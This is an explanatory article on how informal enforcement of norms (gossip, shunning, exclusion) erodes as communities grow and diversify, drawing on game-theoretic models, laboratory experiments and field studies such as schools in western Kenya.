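# How informal norm enforcement erodes as communities grow and diversify

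## What does informal enforcement need in order to work?

In informal norm enforcement, members of a group hold one another to shared rules without help from a court or the police. They gossip about people who break the rules, refuse to deal with them, shut them out or shame them. Economists, legal scholars, sociologists and philosophers have studied this among cattle ranchers, diamond dealers, medieval merchants, scientists and website users. Many of these scholars hold that it works best in small groups whose members know each other, and that it weakens as a group grows or takes in people from elsewhere. People now have the same worry about companies that train advanced AI models, since many of their safety commitments are voluntary.

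Much of the modern interest in informal enforcement goes back to the legal scholar Robert Ellickson, whose book *Order without Law* (1991) described ranchers in a rural Californian county who paid little attention to the law on straying cattle. *The Irrelevance of Law*, a review of the book in the magazine *Reason*, summarizes his central thesis as the claim that close-knit groups tend to develop norms that make their members as well off as possible. The book's other cases range from nineteenth-century whalers to professors who photocopied one another's articles regardless of copyright law.

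Some private dealing does depend on the law, though. In *Norms and Law*, Richman criticised scholars for conflating two kinds of private dealing. In the first, people settle a quarrel privately because both sides know roughly what a court would give them. In the second, the members of a group supply the only sanction, for instance by organised shunning. The term informal enforcement properly applies only to the second kind, which can exist alongside working courts. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2006), in *Legal Institutions and Informal Networks*, cite studies of Wisconsin businessmen, Californian ranchers and Taiwanese entrepreneurs, all of whom relied more on personal relationships than on legal enforcement.

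A *norm* is a rule of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow, and they disapprove of or punish breaches of it. Neighbours who lend each other tools, for example, may expect a borrowed drill to come back clean within the week. *Informal enforcement* means punishing breaches by gossip, refusal to deal, exclusion or shaming, without a court or state, as when the neighbours complain to each other about a man who returned a drill broken. Punishment is *bilateral* if only the victim stops dealing with the cheat, so the drill's owner won't lend to him again but everyone else will. It is *multilateral* if members he never harmed also stop dealing with him, so nobody on the street will lend to him. A *close-knit group* is one whose members deal with one another repeatedly, hear of one another's conduct and can all punish, such as a dozen households that meet daily at the school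 gate. An *exit option* is what a member can earn outside the group after leaving or being expelled. The man who returned the broken drill, for example, could hire tools from a shop in town.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) contrasts norms with shared habits such as brushing one's teeth in the morning, which people do whatever they expect of others. Norms also differ from conventions such as a common sign language, where each person gains by following the rule once others follow it. A norm such as honesty usually requires people to pass up a gain, and the temptation remains even if everyone else is honest. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri holds that people conform to a norm when they believe that enough others follow it and also that enough others think they ought to follow it, and may punish them if they don't. Someone who loses either belief may no longer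 be willing to conform.

### Four requirements

Neighbours' goodwill can keep a purely self-interested person honest only if breaches become known, community members agree on what counts as a breach, enough of them punish it, and the punished person loses something they value.

An experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez (2010), described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that informal enforcement depends on breaches becoming known. One player proposed how to split $10 with another, who could refuse and leave both with nothing. The proposer could offer $5 each, keep $8 and give $2, or let a coin choose between those two splits. Most participants thought that a majority considered both the equal split and the coin fair. Proposers chose the coin most often when responders knew about it and could see whether a proposer had used it. In another version, responders saw only the resulting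 split and could not tell whether the proposer or the coin had chosen it. Keeping $8 then became the most common choice. Strangers dividing a few dollars in a laboratory are weak evidence about a trade or a profession, but the experiment does separate knowing what is fair from expecting anyone to notice a breach.

Disagreement about the rule gives a self-interested person a similar excuse. Xiao and Bicchieri (2010) ran a game in which an investor could give money to a trustee, who could then return some of it or keep it all. When both players started with the same amount, returning some money was both the equal thing to do and a way to return the favour, and most trustees did so. When the investor started with twice as much, returning the favour still meant giving money back, but equality now meant keeping it, and most trustees kept it. It seems that when two principles conflict, people tend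 to support whichever favours them, and a neighbour who wants to punish them has no clear breach to point to.

People who differ can settle on a norm and hold to it if they can punish one another. Reuben and Riedl (2013) set up groups whose members differed in how much they had, how much they could put into a common pot or how much they got out of it. Without any means of punishing, all the groups slid towards contributing nothing. Once members could punish one another, a substantial number of groups settled on everyone contributing the maximum, and others settled on contributions that were fair relative to each other. Because the groups didn't all settle on the same norm, it is unclear what would happen if two of them merged.

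Informal enforcement also needs people who are willing to punish. A neighbour who refuses to lend a ladder to a man who doesn't return things has an awkward conversation and perhaps loses the use of his lawnmower, while the whole street benefits from more honest borrowing. Everyone would therefore rather leave the punishing to someone else. Social scientists call this a second-order public goods problem. Axelrod (1986) explored it with simulated agents that varied in how boldly they cheated and how readily they punished. The agents ended up cheating constantly and never punishing. When Axelrod added a norm of punishing those who had failed to punish, cheating died out.

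A norm that members must punish violators is a less secure fix than it looks, because someone has to enforce that norm too, which raises the same problem again. Axelrod also left out the effort of keeping watch, and members may well stop watching after a long period with few violations.

Exclusion also has to hurt, and it hardly will if the person excluded can cheaply hire nearby what neighbours would have lent. Members of a community can also grow too rich for the threat of communal punishment to work on them, as the economic historian Greif (2000) pointed out in *Historical (and Comparative) Institutional Analysis*.

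### The honesty condition

The theory of repeated games, the branch of game theory about people who meet again and again, brings these requirements together in a single inequality. Take a member in good standing who has one chance to cheat. Honesty pays if

g ≤ p · δ(v − w) / (1 − δ)

Here g is the one-off gain from cheating, and p is the chance that the group learns of it and cuts the cheat off. v is the value per period of good standing, and w is the value per period of being outside the group (the exit option). δ (delta) is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a member puts on the next period compared with this one. It is low for people who are impatient or expect to be gone soon.

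The fraction is the total discounted loss from expulsion. An expelled member gets w instead of v in every later period, and so loses v − w each time. Discounted to today, next period's loss is δ(v − w), the following period's is δ²(v − w), and so on forever. These losses sum to δ(v − w)/(1 − δ). Multiplying by p accounts for the chance that the cheat gets away with it.

For a purely illustrative base case, let g = 5, v = 1, w = 0, δ = 0.9 and p = 0.8. Cheating gains a member as much as five periods of good standing, an outcast gets nothing, and the group catches and excludes a cheat four times in five. The future losses from exclusion have a present value of 0.9 × 1 / 0.1 = 9, so the expected loss from cheating is 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. This exceeds the gain of 5, so members do better by being honest.

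Three of the four requirements determine p: news of the act has to get round, members have to see it as a breach, and they have to do something about it. Even if news always gets round, a group that recognises nine breaches in ten and acts on nine in ten of those has a p of only about 0.8. The fourth requirement is that the cheat has something to lose, which v − w measures separately.

The same arithmetic shows how much depends on whether bystanders join in. Suppose that good standing is worth 1 per period because a member has 20 partners, each worth a twentieth. The victim of a cheat always knows about it, so p rises to 1. But if only the victim walks away, the cheat loses one-twentieth per period, and the right-hand side comes to 0.45, nowhere near 5. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson worked out a fuller version of this problem. In their model people remember only their own dealings, choose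 the most profitable partner available to them, and never again cooperate with anyone who has cheated them. Cooperation then survives only while the number of partners, n, satisfies

n ≤ qδ / (b(1 − δ))

where b is the extra gain from cheating and q is the chance that a given person gets to choose a partner in a given round. Beyond that ceiling, one lost partner among many is too small a price. If members share information they can punish people who have cheated anyone at all, and a larger group becomes possible.

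Many people are not the calculating members that both inequalities describe. They often follow a norm even when they are anonymous and have almost no chance of getting caught. Bicchieri's explanation is that people who have learned to cooperate in a small group carry the habit into new encounters, and drop it only when it has clearly become too great a burden. A group may therefore stay more honest than the inequalities imply, at least for a while.

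It may also become less honest, because v depends on how other people behave. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a single thief who enters an honest community meets hostility or exclusion. If a large band of thieves moves in, the residents stop expecting honesty and see no reason to be honest themselves. In the formula, v falls because good standing among thieves is worth little.

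Growth and diversity can change several of these quantities at once. News travels less reliably through a large group, which lowers p. Newcomers with ties elsewhere have a higher w, and people who doubt that they will meet again have a lower δ. But a larger group also offers a better choice of partners. In Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's model, the best of n possible trades is worth n/(n + 1) on average, so a person with 4 partners can expect 0.8 and a person with 19 can expect 0.95. This is a good reason to let a group grow, but the gains shrink with each new partner, while the difficulties of enforcement do not.

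Greif argues that a community's success can weaken its enforcement. A community that punishes cheats collectively prospers, so it attracts members and they grow rich. Slower news and richer members then undermine the collective punishment. The effect may not show for a long time. In the base case, the right-hand side can fall from 7.2 to 5 before any member has a reason to cheat, and Greif expected people to carry on as before while the changes remained small. Once it falls slightly below 5, everyone in the same position has a reason to cheat.

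### What "erosion" can mean

People who complain that a norm has eroded may mean that members break it more often, punish fewer of the breaches, or no longer agree on what the norm is. Any one of these can happen without the others.

More frequent breaches are the obvious sign of erosion, but on Greif's account they may come late. A low number of breaches can also mislead. The anthropologist Turnbull (1972) reported that starving hunter-gatherers among the Ik began hunting alone to avoid sharing their prey. Nobody was openly refusing to share, but little sharing can have taken place. Still, the norm must have kept some force, because otherwise the hunters would have had no need to hide.

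The share of known breaches that go unpunished is a better measure of failing enforcement than a fall in the number of punishments, which may only mean that there are fewer breaches. In the base case, enforcement works so well that everyone is honest and nobody needs to be punished. The unpunished share can rise while conduct still looks good, if members are honest out of habit and have not yet noticed that the threat of punishment has gone.

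Loss of agreement is harder to measure, and some disagreement is harmless. In *International Norm Disputes*, Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023) found that norms between states are likely to weaken when challengers deny their core claims. Disputes over how a norm applies tend to leave it robust, unless they become permanent. Neighbours who argue about whether a week's loan includes the bank holiday still agree that borrowed drills should be returned, whereas a newcomer who thinks anyone may keep a tool from an open garage is disputing the rule itself.

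Scholars have often reached competing conclusions about the strength of norms because they measure it differently. In *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025), Lesch and Zimmermann reviewed studies that measure a norm's strength by its legal standing, by whether states comply with it, or by how far they agree on it.

Breaches can also weaken a norm that people still endorse. Bicchieri and Xiao (2009) had participants divide money with a partner who had no say in the matter. Beforehand, they told some participants what earlier players had done, some what earlier players thought one ought to do, and some both. Either message alone influenced how generous people were. When the two conflicted, only the information about what others had done had an effect. Members of a group may therefore keep professing a norm for some time after visible breaches by others have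 led them to stop following it.

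## Why does growth alone weaken enforcement?

Late joiners usually differ from a group's founders, so growth and diversity tend to occur together. To isolate the effect of growth, suppose that N, the number of members, increases but every newcomer is identical to the existing members, with the same patience, exit option, and idea of what counts as cheating.

Under bilateral punishment, adding even one trader can end honest trade. In the earlier base case, δ is 0.9, and a trader gains 5 by cheating and loses 9 if all his future trade ends. If each period a trader meets one of the N − 1 others at random, a cheat who loses only his victim's trade loses one meeting in every N − 1, so his loss falls to 9/(N − 1). Two traders stay honest because the loss of 9 exceeds the gain of 5, but a third trader reduces the loss to 4.5, and all three then do better by cheating.

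Patience can make up for this, but the amount needed soon becomes unrealistic. Three traders need a discount factor (δ) of at least 0.91, 21 traders need 0.99, and a thousand need about 0.9998. Frequent dealing has the same effect as patience, since people discount tomorrow's trade less than next year's. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of the game theory, Wolitzky (2022) concludes that bilateral punishment can still support cooperation in a large population if each pair meets often. Neighbours on a street often satisfy that condition, but buyers and sellers in a city rarely do.

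The ceiling on partners that Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson derived is higher in their own worked example because they made the temptation tiny. In a society of 1,000 people, where δ is 0.85 and cheating adds only 0.0001 to a trade worth up to 1, a member can sustain honest dealings with up to 56 partners. A network of 57 people therefore cooperates, but in a network of 58, cheating is more profitable by a difference in the seventh decimal place. Real members differ in patience and temptation, so in an actual group a few would probably start cheating well before the fifty-eighth member arrived, and others long after.

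### News in a larger group

If everyone hears of every breach and punishes it, a group's size doesn't weaken enforcement. A cheat loses all his future trade, worth 9 in the base case, whether the group has three members or three thousand. This holds even if he can deal with all the others at once, because his gain from cheating and his future losses grow in the same proportion. Wolitzky sees no obvious reason why larger groups should find cooperation harder under such perfect monitoring, but he adds that they might have more trouble agreeing on a rule. The models start with a rule already in place.

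The argument that growth weakens enforcement is mostly about information. If p, the chance that the group finds out and cuts the cheat off, drops from 1 to 0.5, the expected loss drops from 9 to 4.5. That is less than the 5 gained by cheating, so honesty is no longer the better choice. Growth has this effect if it pushes p below the break-even value of 5/9, or about 0.56.

It easily can if people go on knowing the same number of others while the group expands around them. Dixit (2007), in *Economic Governance 2*, a set of lecture slides, gives a formula for the simplest case. If any two members know each other with probability a, the chance that two particular members share an acquaintance is

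1 − (1 − a²)^(N − 2)

Suppose everyone knows about 20 people. In a group of 50, any two members almost certainly have an acquaintance in common. In a group of 1,000 the chance is about 33 per cent, and in a group of 10,000 about 4 per cent. A cheat in the largest group can be fairly sure that his last partner and his next one have no acquaintance in common.

People don't form acquaintances at random, though. Their friends tend to know each other, and a few members with distant contacts can keep the chains between strangers short even in a very large network. The shape of the network therefore matters as well as its size. Wolitzky describes work by Ali and Miller, who found that when each member can have only a limited number of partners, incentives are strongest in cliques where everyone deals with everyone else. In a large population made up of such cliques, people could be as honest within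 their own clique as they would be in a village.

Deliberate monitoring has a similar limit. Suppose a group can check ten randomly chosen members in each period. A cheat is caught with probability 10/N, so the expected loss from cheating in the base case is 90/N. Honesty stops being worthwhile when the group grows from 18 members to 19. The group could keep honesty worthwhile as it grew by checking more members, but a fixed number of checks will eventually be too few.

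The problem is worse when members can see only a combined result. Households that share a water source, for instance, may all notice that the water has become dirty without knowing who dirtied it. They could agree to stop cooperating whenever pollution passes a certain level. But pollution also varies by chance, and in a large group one household's waste will rarely be what pushes it past that level. At best, the probability that it does falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of households, so a hundredfold increase in size cuts it to a tenth.

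Even that best case is out of reach. If the households set the line where one household matters most, accidents would constantly trigger punishment and destroy the cooperation they wanted to protect. If they move the line to make accidental punishment rare, each household's influence shrinks much faster as the group grows. Wolitzky reports a result with Sugaya showing that such collective punishment works in a large group only if 1 − δ shrinks almost exponentially as N rises, which requires more patience than any real community has.

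### Retaliation among strangers

In small groups, where members can see how others behave, the threat of exclusion is enough to deter cheating, according to Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Sustaining Cooperation*, whereas large groups with less information can rely on contagion. Contagion lets a group punish cheats without knowing who they are. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, and Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, showed how this works. In their basic setting, people meet at random, cannot recognise each other, and know only how their own partners have treated them.

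Everyone begins by cooperating, and anyone who meets a cheat starts cheating too. Suppose Anna cheats Ben. In the next round Ben cheats whomever he meets, that person starts cheating in the round after, and the number of cheats roughly doubles each round. Cheating reaches a thousand people in about ten rounds and a million in about twenty. Once it has reached everyone, Anna can find nobody honest to trade with. If she foresees this and cares enough about the future, she won't cheat Ben.

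This takes only modest patience. For a rough estimate using the base-case numbers, suppose Anna gains 5 in each of the first ten rounds and loses 1 in every later round. The later losses deter her if δ¹⁰ is at least 5/6, which requires a δ of about 0.98. For a million strangers, the figure is about 0.99. Bilateral punishment among a thousand traders needed 0.9998. Retaliation spreads exponentially, so the required patience depends on the logarithm of the group's size and barely rises as the group grows.

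Ben may not want to retaliate, though. If Anna is the only cheat so far, nearly everyone else is still honest, and he may prefer to accept his loss and keep cooperation going for a few more rounds. Ellison solved this by softening the punishment. In one version, everyone occasionally starts cooperating again in response to a public random signal. The signal can be set so that members are just indifferent about cheating first. Once cheating has begun to spread, retaliation becomes the better choice because there is less honest trade left to protect. Wolitzky calls the realism of such strategies "debatable", which seems too mild, since they require thousands of strangers to abandon honesty and then resume it on a signal.

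Mistakes are also a problem, because in the simplest version a single accidental slip ends cooperation across the whole society. Ellison's softer punishment tolerates a small amount of error, but the larger the group, the rarer errors must be. If each person slips once in a thousand dealings, a society of a thousand has about one slip per round, so retaliation never stops.

A few people who always cheat do even more damage. Sugaya and Wolitzky considered anonymous players who each have a small, fixed chance of being someone who always cheats. They proved that once the population is large enough, almost everyone ends up cheating, however patient they are. To see why, take a thousand people with a 1 per cent chance each. The probability that exactly ten of them always cheat is about 12.6 per cent, and for eleven it is about 11.4 per cent. If there are ten, an ordinary member who decides to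 cheat forever makes the society look exactly like one with eleven. The others already had to be prepared for eleven, so they hardly react, and nothing deters the ordinary member from cheating.

Recognising people solves this problem if the same pairs meet often, because members can shun known cheats and trust the rest. If the same pairs seldom meet, each person learns about only one other member per round, so keeping track of everybody takes about as many rounds as there are members. Punishment is then too far off to deter anyone. Observing a few extra members each round doesn't help unless that number grows with the population.

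Gossip helps because, if partners tell each other what they think of everyone else, the amount of information exchanged grows with the group. Cooperation then needs only the modest patience it needed under contagion. Kandori had already shown that a community can sustain any mutually beneficial arrangement if its members carry labels, such as a reputation, membership or licence, and somebody updates them systematically. Both remedies require people to report honestly, and a member who believes that cooperation has broken down for good has no reason to warn anyone. Models by Ali and Miller suggest that temporary ostracism can encourage truthful reports where permanent ostracism can't.

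The label also has to include the right information. Suppose a member's record shows only that she once refused to honour a deal. She may have been cheating, or she may have been punishing a cheat as the norm required. If others can't tell which, they may punish her for enforcing the norm. Wolitzky notes that it is enough to record how both sides behaved in each past dealing. A newcomer to a large market may learn that two people quarrelled without learning why, which people in a village would usually know.

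### Groups in the laboratory

Laboratory groups don't always cooperate less as they grow. *Group Size and the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) compared groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100 students. Each student could keep tokens or put them into a common account, which paid every member a fraction of each token's value. When that fraction was 0.3, the groups of 40 and 100 contributed more than the groups of 4 and 10. When it was 0.75, size made no clear difference.

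Nobody in that experiment could punish anyone, so it provides little evidence about enforcement. Members of the larger groups also had more reason to be generous, because at a fraction of 0.3, each token in the common account was worth 1.2 tokens in total to a group of four and 30 to a group of a hundred. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that people simply stop caring about the common good once a group gets large.

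Carpenter (2007), in *Punishing Free-Riders*, tested enforcement more directly. He let members pay to punish each other, and varied both the size of the groups and how many of the others each member could monitor. Large groups contributed no less than small ones, because their members kept punishing. Contributions fell when monitoring became harder. This fits the theory well, since contributions fell because members had less information, not because groups were larger. But laboratory groups get their information from the experimenter, so they can't show how much information a real group would lose as it grew.

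The evidence for contagious retaliation is more mixed. In *Cooperation among Strangers under the Shadow of the Future*, Camera and Casari (2009) had people play in groups of four without knowing whom they were facing. Cooperation could survive under anonymity, but participants disliked retaliating indiscriminately, which the contagion models require, and the chance to punish a particular partner raised cooperation. In a group of four, the consequences of cheating also come back to the cheat within a few rounds. The experiment doesn't show whether cooperation would survive the longer delay among a thousand strangers.

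Members of a small group may also know about a breach but like the culprit too much to act on it. Princeton University's honour code requires students to report cheating in examinations, and a student who keeps quiet also breaks the code. Yet in surveys, more than 60 per cent said they would not turn in a friend, according to *Governance Institutions and Economic Activity* (Dixit, 2009). Growth could conceivably help here, since people may find it easier to report a stranger.

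### Traders on a circle

The calculations so far assumed that a newcomer was equally likely to meet any member. Dixit (2003) dropped that assumption in *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement*. In his model, a larger world contains people who are further apart, and once it passes a certain size, growth can make people cheat partners they used to treat honestly.

The traders sit evenly spaced around a circle with a circumference of 2L, so that nobody is more than L away from anyone else. Distance can stand for miles, or for differences in occupation or custom. Three things depend on it:

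- The chance of meeting a trader at distance x falls in proportion to e^(−αx), so people mostly meet their neighbours.
- When someone gets cheated, news of it reaches a person at distance y from the victim with probability e^(−βy).
- The gains from trade rise in proportion to e^(θx), perhaps because distant people have goods that neighbours lack.

In the first of two periods, traders are paired at random, and each decides whether to be honest or to cheat. In the second, they meet new partners, and anyone who has heard that a partner cheated will not deal with him honestly. The same two people almost never meet twice, so a victim can't retaliate in person. A trader stays honest only if the gain from cheating is smaller than what he expects to lose when the news reaches his next partner.

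Cheating a neighbour is risky because the people who will hear about it are the ones the cheat is likely to meet next. Cheating someone far away is safer because the victim complains to his own neighbours, whom the cheat probably won't meet. Pairs are therefore honest with each other up to some distance X and cheat beyond it.

On a small enough circle, X covers everybody. Let L* be the largest L for which this is true. On a circle of that size, a trader who meets the person directly opposite him is just indifferent between honesty and cheating. If he cheats her, the news spreads from her in both directions around the circle and reaches him from both sides.

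If the circle grows slightly because people are added on the far side from a trader, the range over which he trades honestly shrinks. At the old maximum distance, L*, he was indifferent between cheating and trading honestly. Suppose he meets a partner at that distance on his left. On the smaller circle, the people at the same distance on his right were her immediate neighbours and were almost certain to hear if he cheated her. The new people now separate them from her, so they may not hear. That makes cheating her a little safer, so he now does it. By the same reasoning, he also cheats people slightly closer than L*.

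Growth also gives a trader a reason to stay honest, because the new people at the far end are valuable trading partners and cheating someone nearby puts that trade at risk. If the gains from trade rise steeply with distance and news travels far, this can outweigh the weakening effect of growth. Dixit's numerical calculations suggest that it doesn't for plausible values. As the circle keeps growing, the range of honesty shrinks towards a lower limit. But if news fades quickly enough, honesty disappears once the circle reaches a certain size.

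Let k stand for α − θ, which has to be positive. By Dixit's formula, a trader whose world is honest out to distance X then gains an extra

V(X, L) = α(1 − e^(−kX)) / (k(1 − e^(−αL)))

In a larger world, more of a trader's meetings are with people outside the honest range, so V would fall even if X stayed the same.

### When outside enforcement pays

Courts or other outside enforcers could, at a cost c, make everyone honest at any distance. The payoff is then V(L, L) − c, compared with V(X, L) if the traders rely on themselves. The table illustrates this with α = 1, θ = 0.5, c = 0.4 and an assumed L* of 2. The values of X for the two larger worlds are made up to show the pattern.

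| World size (L) | Honest range without courts (X) | Payoff without courts | Payoff with courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.24 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.46 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.11 | 1.24 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 0.90 | 1.51 |

In the two smaller worlds courts are a waste of money, because everyone is honest without them. At L = 3 they are worth having, but traders are still worse off than at L = 2. Only in a much larger world do the gains from distant trade make up for the cost of courts. With c at 0.6, traders would never recover their old payoff, since the payoff with courts could not rise above 1.4. In his lectures Dixit jokingly called this possibility an "anti-globalization theorem". He concludes that worlds of intermediate size do worst, because they are too big to police themselves and too small to make outside enforcement worthwhile.

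The model compares circles of different sizes and doesn't follow one circle as it grows. A real community might keep its old arrangements long after courts had become the better choice, or build courts too early. The model also leaves out middlemen and others whose contacts reach across the circle, although Dixit's *Two-Tier Market Institutions* later modelled local monitors who pass news of cheating from one sub-market to another.

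In *Relation-based versus Rule-based Governance*, John Shuhe Li (2003) found a similar turning point by comparing the costs of enforcing agreements through personal relationships and through an impartial state. A state has to draft laws and pay for courts and police before it can enforce a single contract, but each additional contract then costs almost nothing to enforce. Relationships need hardly any such investment, but traders have to screen, test and watch each partner. This costs more as business expands, because a trader starts with his brothers, moves on to cousins and classmates, and ends up with strangers.

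Li drew the two cost curves without numbers, but suppose that managing n partners costs 0.05n² through relationships and 100 + n through rules. With 20 partners, relationships cost 20 and rules cost 120. With 100 partners, relationships cost 500 and rules cost 200. The costs are equal at about 56 partners, which matches the ceiling in Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's example only by coincidence. Well before that point, adding a partner costs more through relationships than through rules. The thirtieth partner, for example, adds about 3 to the cost of relationships and would add only 1 under rules, but no single trader will pay the fixed cost of 100 to save 2.

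The turning point can come much later than 56. According to a study that Li cites, the association of Toyota's parts suppliers had some 156 member firms in 1973, and only three left over the next eleven years. A large company with strong reasons to monitor its suppliers can evidently sustain many more relationships than an ordinary trader. Partners can also hold each other to anything they can both observe, such as whether a supplier made a real effort in an emergency, while a court can act only on what outsiders can verify. The cost curves leave out this advantage of relationships.

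Groups seldom replace informal enforcement with law all at once. In Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's model, traders can buy an enforceable contract with anyone in society, and making contracts cheaper has almost no effect at first. When a contract costs 0.08 and the best possible trade is worth 1, traders keep all 56 informal partners and use contracts in about 1 per cent of trades. At 0.06 they keep 54 partners and use contracts in 3 per cent of trades. At 0.02 they keep only 13 and use contracts in 76 per cent. Cheaper contracts make losing an informal partner less painful, so the threat of losing one supports fewer honest relationships. Traders can end up worse off when contracts get cheaper, because they pay for them more often.

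Masten and Prufer (2014) likewise found, in a model of merchants, that communities and courts tend to support different kinds of transaction, and that courts weaken community enforcement. Building courts in response to growth may therefore speed up the decline of norms that growth has already strained. This needn't be a loss if the courts work well, but it is a serious one if they prove slow or corrupt after people have stopped relying on each other.

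Li worried most about the transition from personal relationships to formal enforcement. Personal relationships expand the market, but the larger market makes them too expensive, and newcomers give existing partners more people to switch to, which makes old commitments less credible. Meanwhile, the courts, auditors and credit records that could replace them take years to develop and need funding. He thought East Asian economies were caught in this transition when they opened their financial systems before the 1997 crisis. Outsiders could not see which relationships were failing, so they kept lending until they panicked. The crisis had other possible causes, including weak bank regulation and ordinary financial panic, so it is not a clean test of his theory.

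## What changes when entrants can leave or come from another culture?

A group's norms can become harder to enforce even if its size stays the same, if it has less influence over some of its members. Suppose an *incumbent*, who was there when the norm formed, retires, and an *entrant*, who arrived later, takes their place. The group watches the entrant as closely as it watched the incumbent, and either could gain 5 by cheating. In the base case of the honesty condition, the incumbent expected to lose 7.2 by cheating and so stayed honest.

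Entrants have less to lose from expulsion when they can go elsewhere. If an expelled entrant can still earn 0.4 per period in the next town, expulsion reduces their earnings by only 0.6 per period, and the expected loss from cheating falls to 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 / 0.1 = 4.32. That is less than the gain of 5, so the entrant cheats. Entrants gain by cheating whenever they could earn more than about 0.31 per period elsewhere, even though life outside may be much worse than membership.

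A short horizon has the same effect. An entrant with no exit option but a δ of 0.8 expects to lose 0.8 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 3.2, and also cheats. This entrant may be as patient as the incumbents but have a one-in-nine chance each period of moving away for good, which gives a δ of 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8. An entrant with both the short horizon and the exit option expects to lose only 1.92.

The group can respond by trusting entrants with less. If an entrant could gain at most 3 by cheating, even the one with the short horizon would stay honest. A merchant can do this by sending small consignments first, but someone who needs a surgeon or a business partner has to trust them with a lot from the start.

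Entrants who cheat can eventually change what incumbents do, as the band of thieves did when they moved into an honest community. Suppose new cheats arrive as fast as the group expels old ones, and a dealing with a cheat is worth 0 to an incumbent instead of 1. When 30 per cent of dealings are with cheats, good standing is worth 0.7 per period and an incumbent's expected loss from cheating is 5.04, just enough to deter it. At 31 per cent the expected loss falls below the required 5, and incumbents start cheating too. If a dealing with a cheat is worth −1 instead of 0, they start at about 15 per cent.

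### Cheating and starting again

In many repeated-game models, people can leave one partner and find another who knows nothing about their past. Suppose each trader has one partner at a time, and a partnership is worth 1 per period to each partner. A trader who cheats gains 5, loses his partner and finds a new one the next period. If the new partnership is worth 1 from the start, he loses nothing by switching. In the honesty condition, w then equals v, so the right-hand side is zero and traders will cheat however patient they are.

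Cooperation can survive if new partnerships are unprofitable at first. Suppose new partners are so cautious that neither earns anything for the first eight periods. Cheating then costs 9 × (1 − 0.9⁸) = 5.1, slightly more than it gains, whereas seven such periods would not be enough. Real partners would probably begin with small deals and work up to larger ones. Either way, a trader is reluctant to cheat because he would lose the trust he has built with this partner and have to build it again with the next.

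The eight lean periods are hard on honest people, who have to go through them again whenever a partner dies or moves away. The practice is also hard to keep up, because two strangers who both intend to stay would rather skip the lean periods, and if everybody skipped them, cheats would have nothing to fear. A few habitual cheats can help sustain it by giving everyone else a reason to stay careful with strangers.

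All of this assumes that the next partner hears nothing about a person's past behavior. A landlord who asks for a reference from the previous landlord worsens the exit option of every bad tenant in town. So w depends partly on how far news of bad behavior travels, and that news often stops at the edge of a community.

### What social distance does to punishment

*Social distance* is the degree to which two people lack shared ties, language, customs or institutions that would let each learn about and punish the other. A market stallholder is socially closer to a cousin who runs another stall there than to a foreign wholesaler passing through. Distance can weaken enforcement because news doesn't pass between groups, exclusion does an outsider little harm, or the two sides disagree about what the norm requires.

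On Dixit's circle of traders, news of cheating faded gradually with distance. In *Social Distance and Self-Enforcing Exchange*, by the economist Leeson, it stops at the border between two groups. When a trader cheats someone, everyone in the victim's group hears about it and refuses to deal with him again, but the other group never finds out. Suppose four-fifths of his trade is with his own group. Cheating one of its members then has an expected cost of 0.8 × 7.2 = 5.76, so he doesn't do it. Cheating an outsider has an expected cost of only 0.2 × 7.2 = 1.44, so he does. He cares only about money in this example, though an observer might conclude that he is honest with his own group because he likes them better.

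Even if everyone learns that someone has broken a norm, a group can withhold only the benefits it provides. Miguel and Gugerty (2004) write in *Ethnic Diversity, Social Sanctions, and Public Goods in Kenya* that ethnic and kinship networks in rural western Kenya provide insurance, access to land, help with disputes, and friendship. A family that shirks its share of communal work may lose some of that support from its own group. Neighbours from another group never provided it, so they have much less to withhold.

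Miguel and Gugerty modelled the extreme case, in which each group can punish only its own members. Suppose every household in a village can pay 0.9 towards a school, and every household gets a benefit of 1.5 times the share of households that pay. In a village with one ethnic group, social pressure makes everyone pay, and each household has a net gain of 0.6.

If a fifth of the households belong to another group, that group has no reason to pressure its own members to pay, because if they all paid, each would spend 0.9 and get back only an extra 0.3. The majority has no way to pressure them either, so the school gets four-fifths of the money it would get if everyone paid. Funding shrinks as the minority grows. Once the minority passes 40 per cent, majority households would also get back less than they spent, so nobody pays, although everyone would be better off if everyone did.

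This bleak result depends on the assumption that the groups never bargain. Fearon and Laitin (1996) argued that groups which deal with each other repeatedly can keep the peace, either by threatening to retaliate or by punishing their own members for wronging outsiders. For example, elders who want to keep trading with the next village have good reason to discipline a young man who robs it.

When people disagree about the norm itself, someone who breaks it may not be cheating. Miguel and Gugerty describe village committees that struggled to collect fees for maintaining wells, partly because many residents believed that well water should be free to all local people. A household that refused to pay for this reason broke the committee's norm but followed its own. Better information would help a group catch more cheats, but in this case it would only reveal the extent of the disagreement.

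Treating such people as cheats can make matters worse. Suppose that in each period there is a one-in-ten chance that the group expels an entrant who is honest by her own standards. Good standing then protects her less and doesn't last as long, so the right-hand side of the honesty condition falls from 7.2 to 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 3.3. She would have done better by staying honest if the group had left her alone or explained the rule to her, but now she does better by cheating on purpose.

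### Schools and wells in western Kenya

Miguel and Gugerty looked for these effects in 84 primary schools in Busia and Teso, two rural districts where most people are Luhya, Teso or Luo. The government paid the teachers, and parents had to raise the money for desks, books, chalk and classrooms. They paid annual fees and gave at *harambees*, public fundraisers where individuals came forward to pay while the crowd cheered.

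People often choose where to live, which makes it hard to tell whether diversity causes a problem or just occurs in the same places. This was less of a concern in Miguel and Gugerty's study area, where settlement patterns largely dated from nineteenth-century migrations and wars. Of 507 local households in one survey, only three had bought or sold any land in 1997–8. Parents could still choose between nearby schools, so Miguel and Gugerty measured diversity among residents of the surrounding area, as the chance that two randomly chosen residents came from different ethnic groups.

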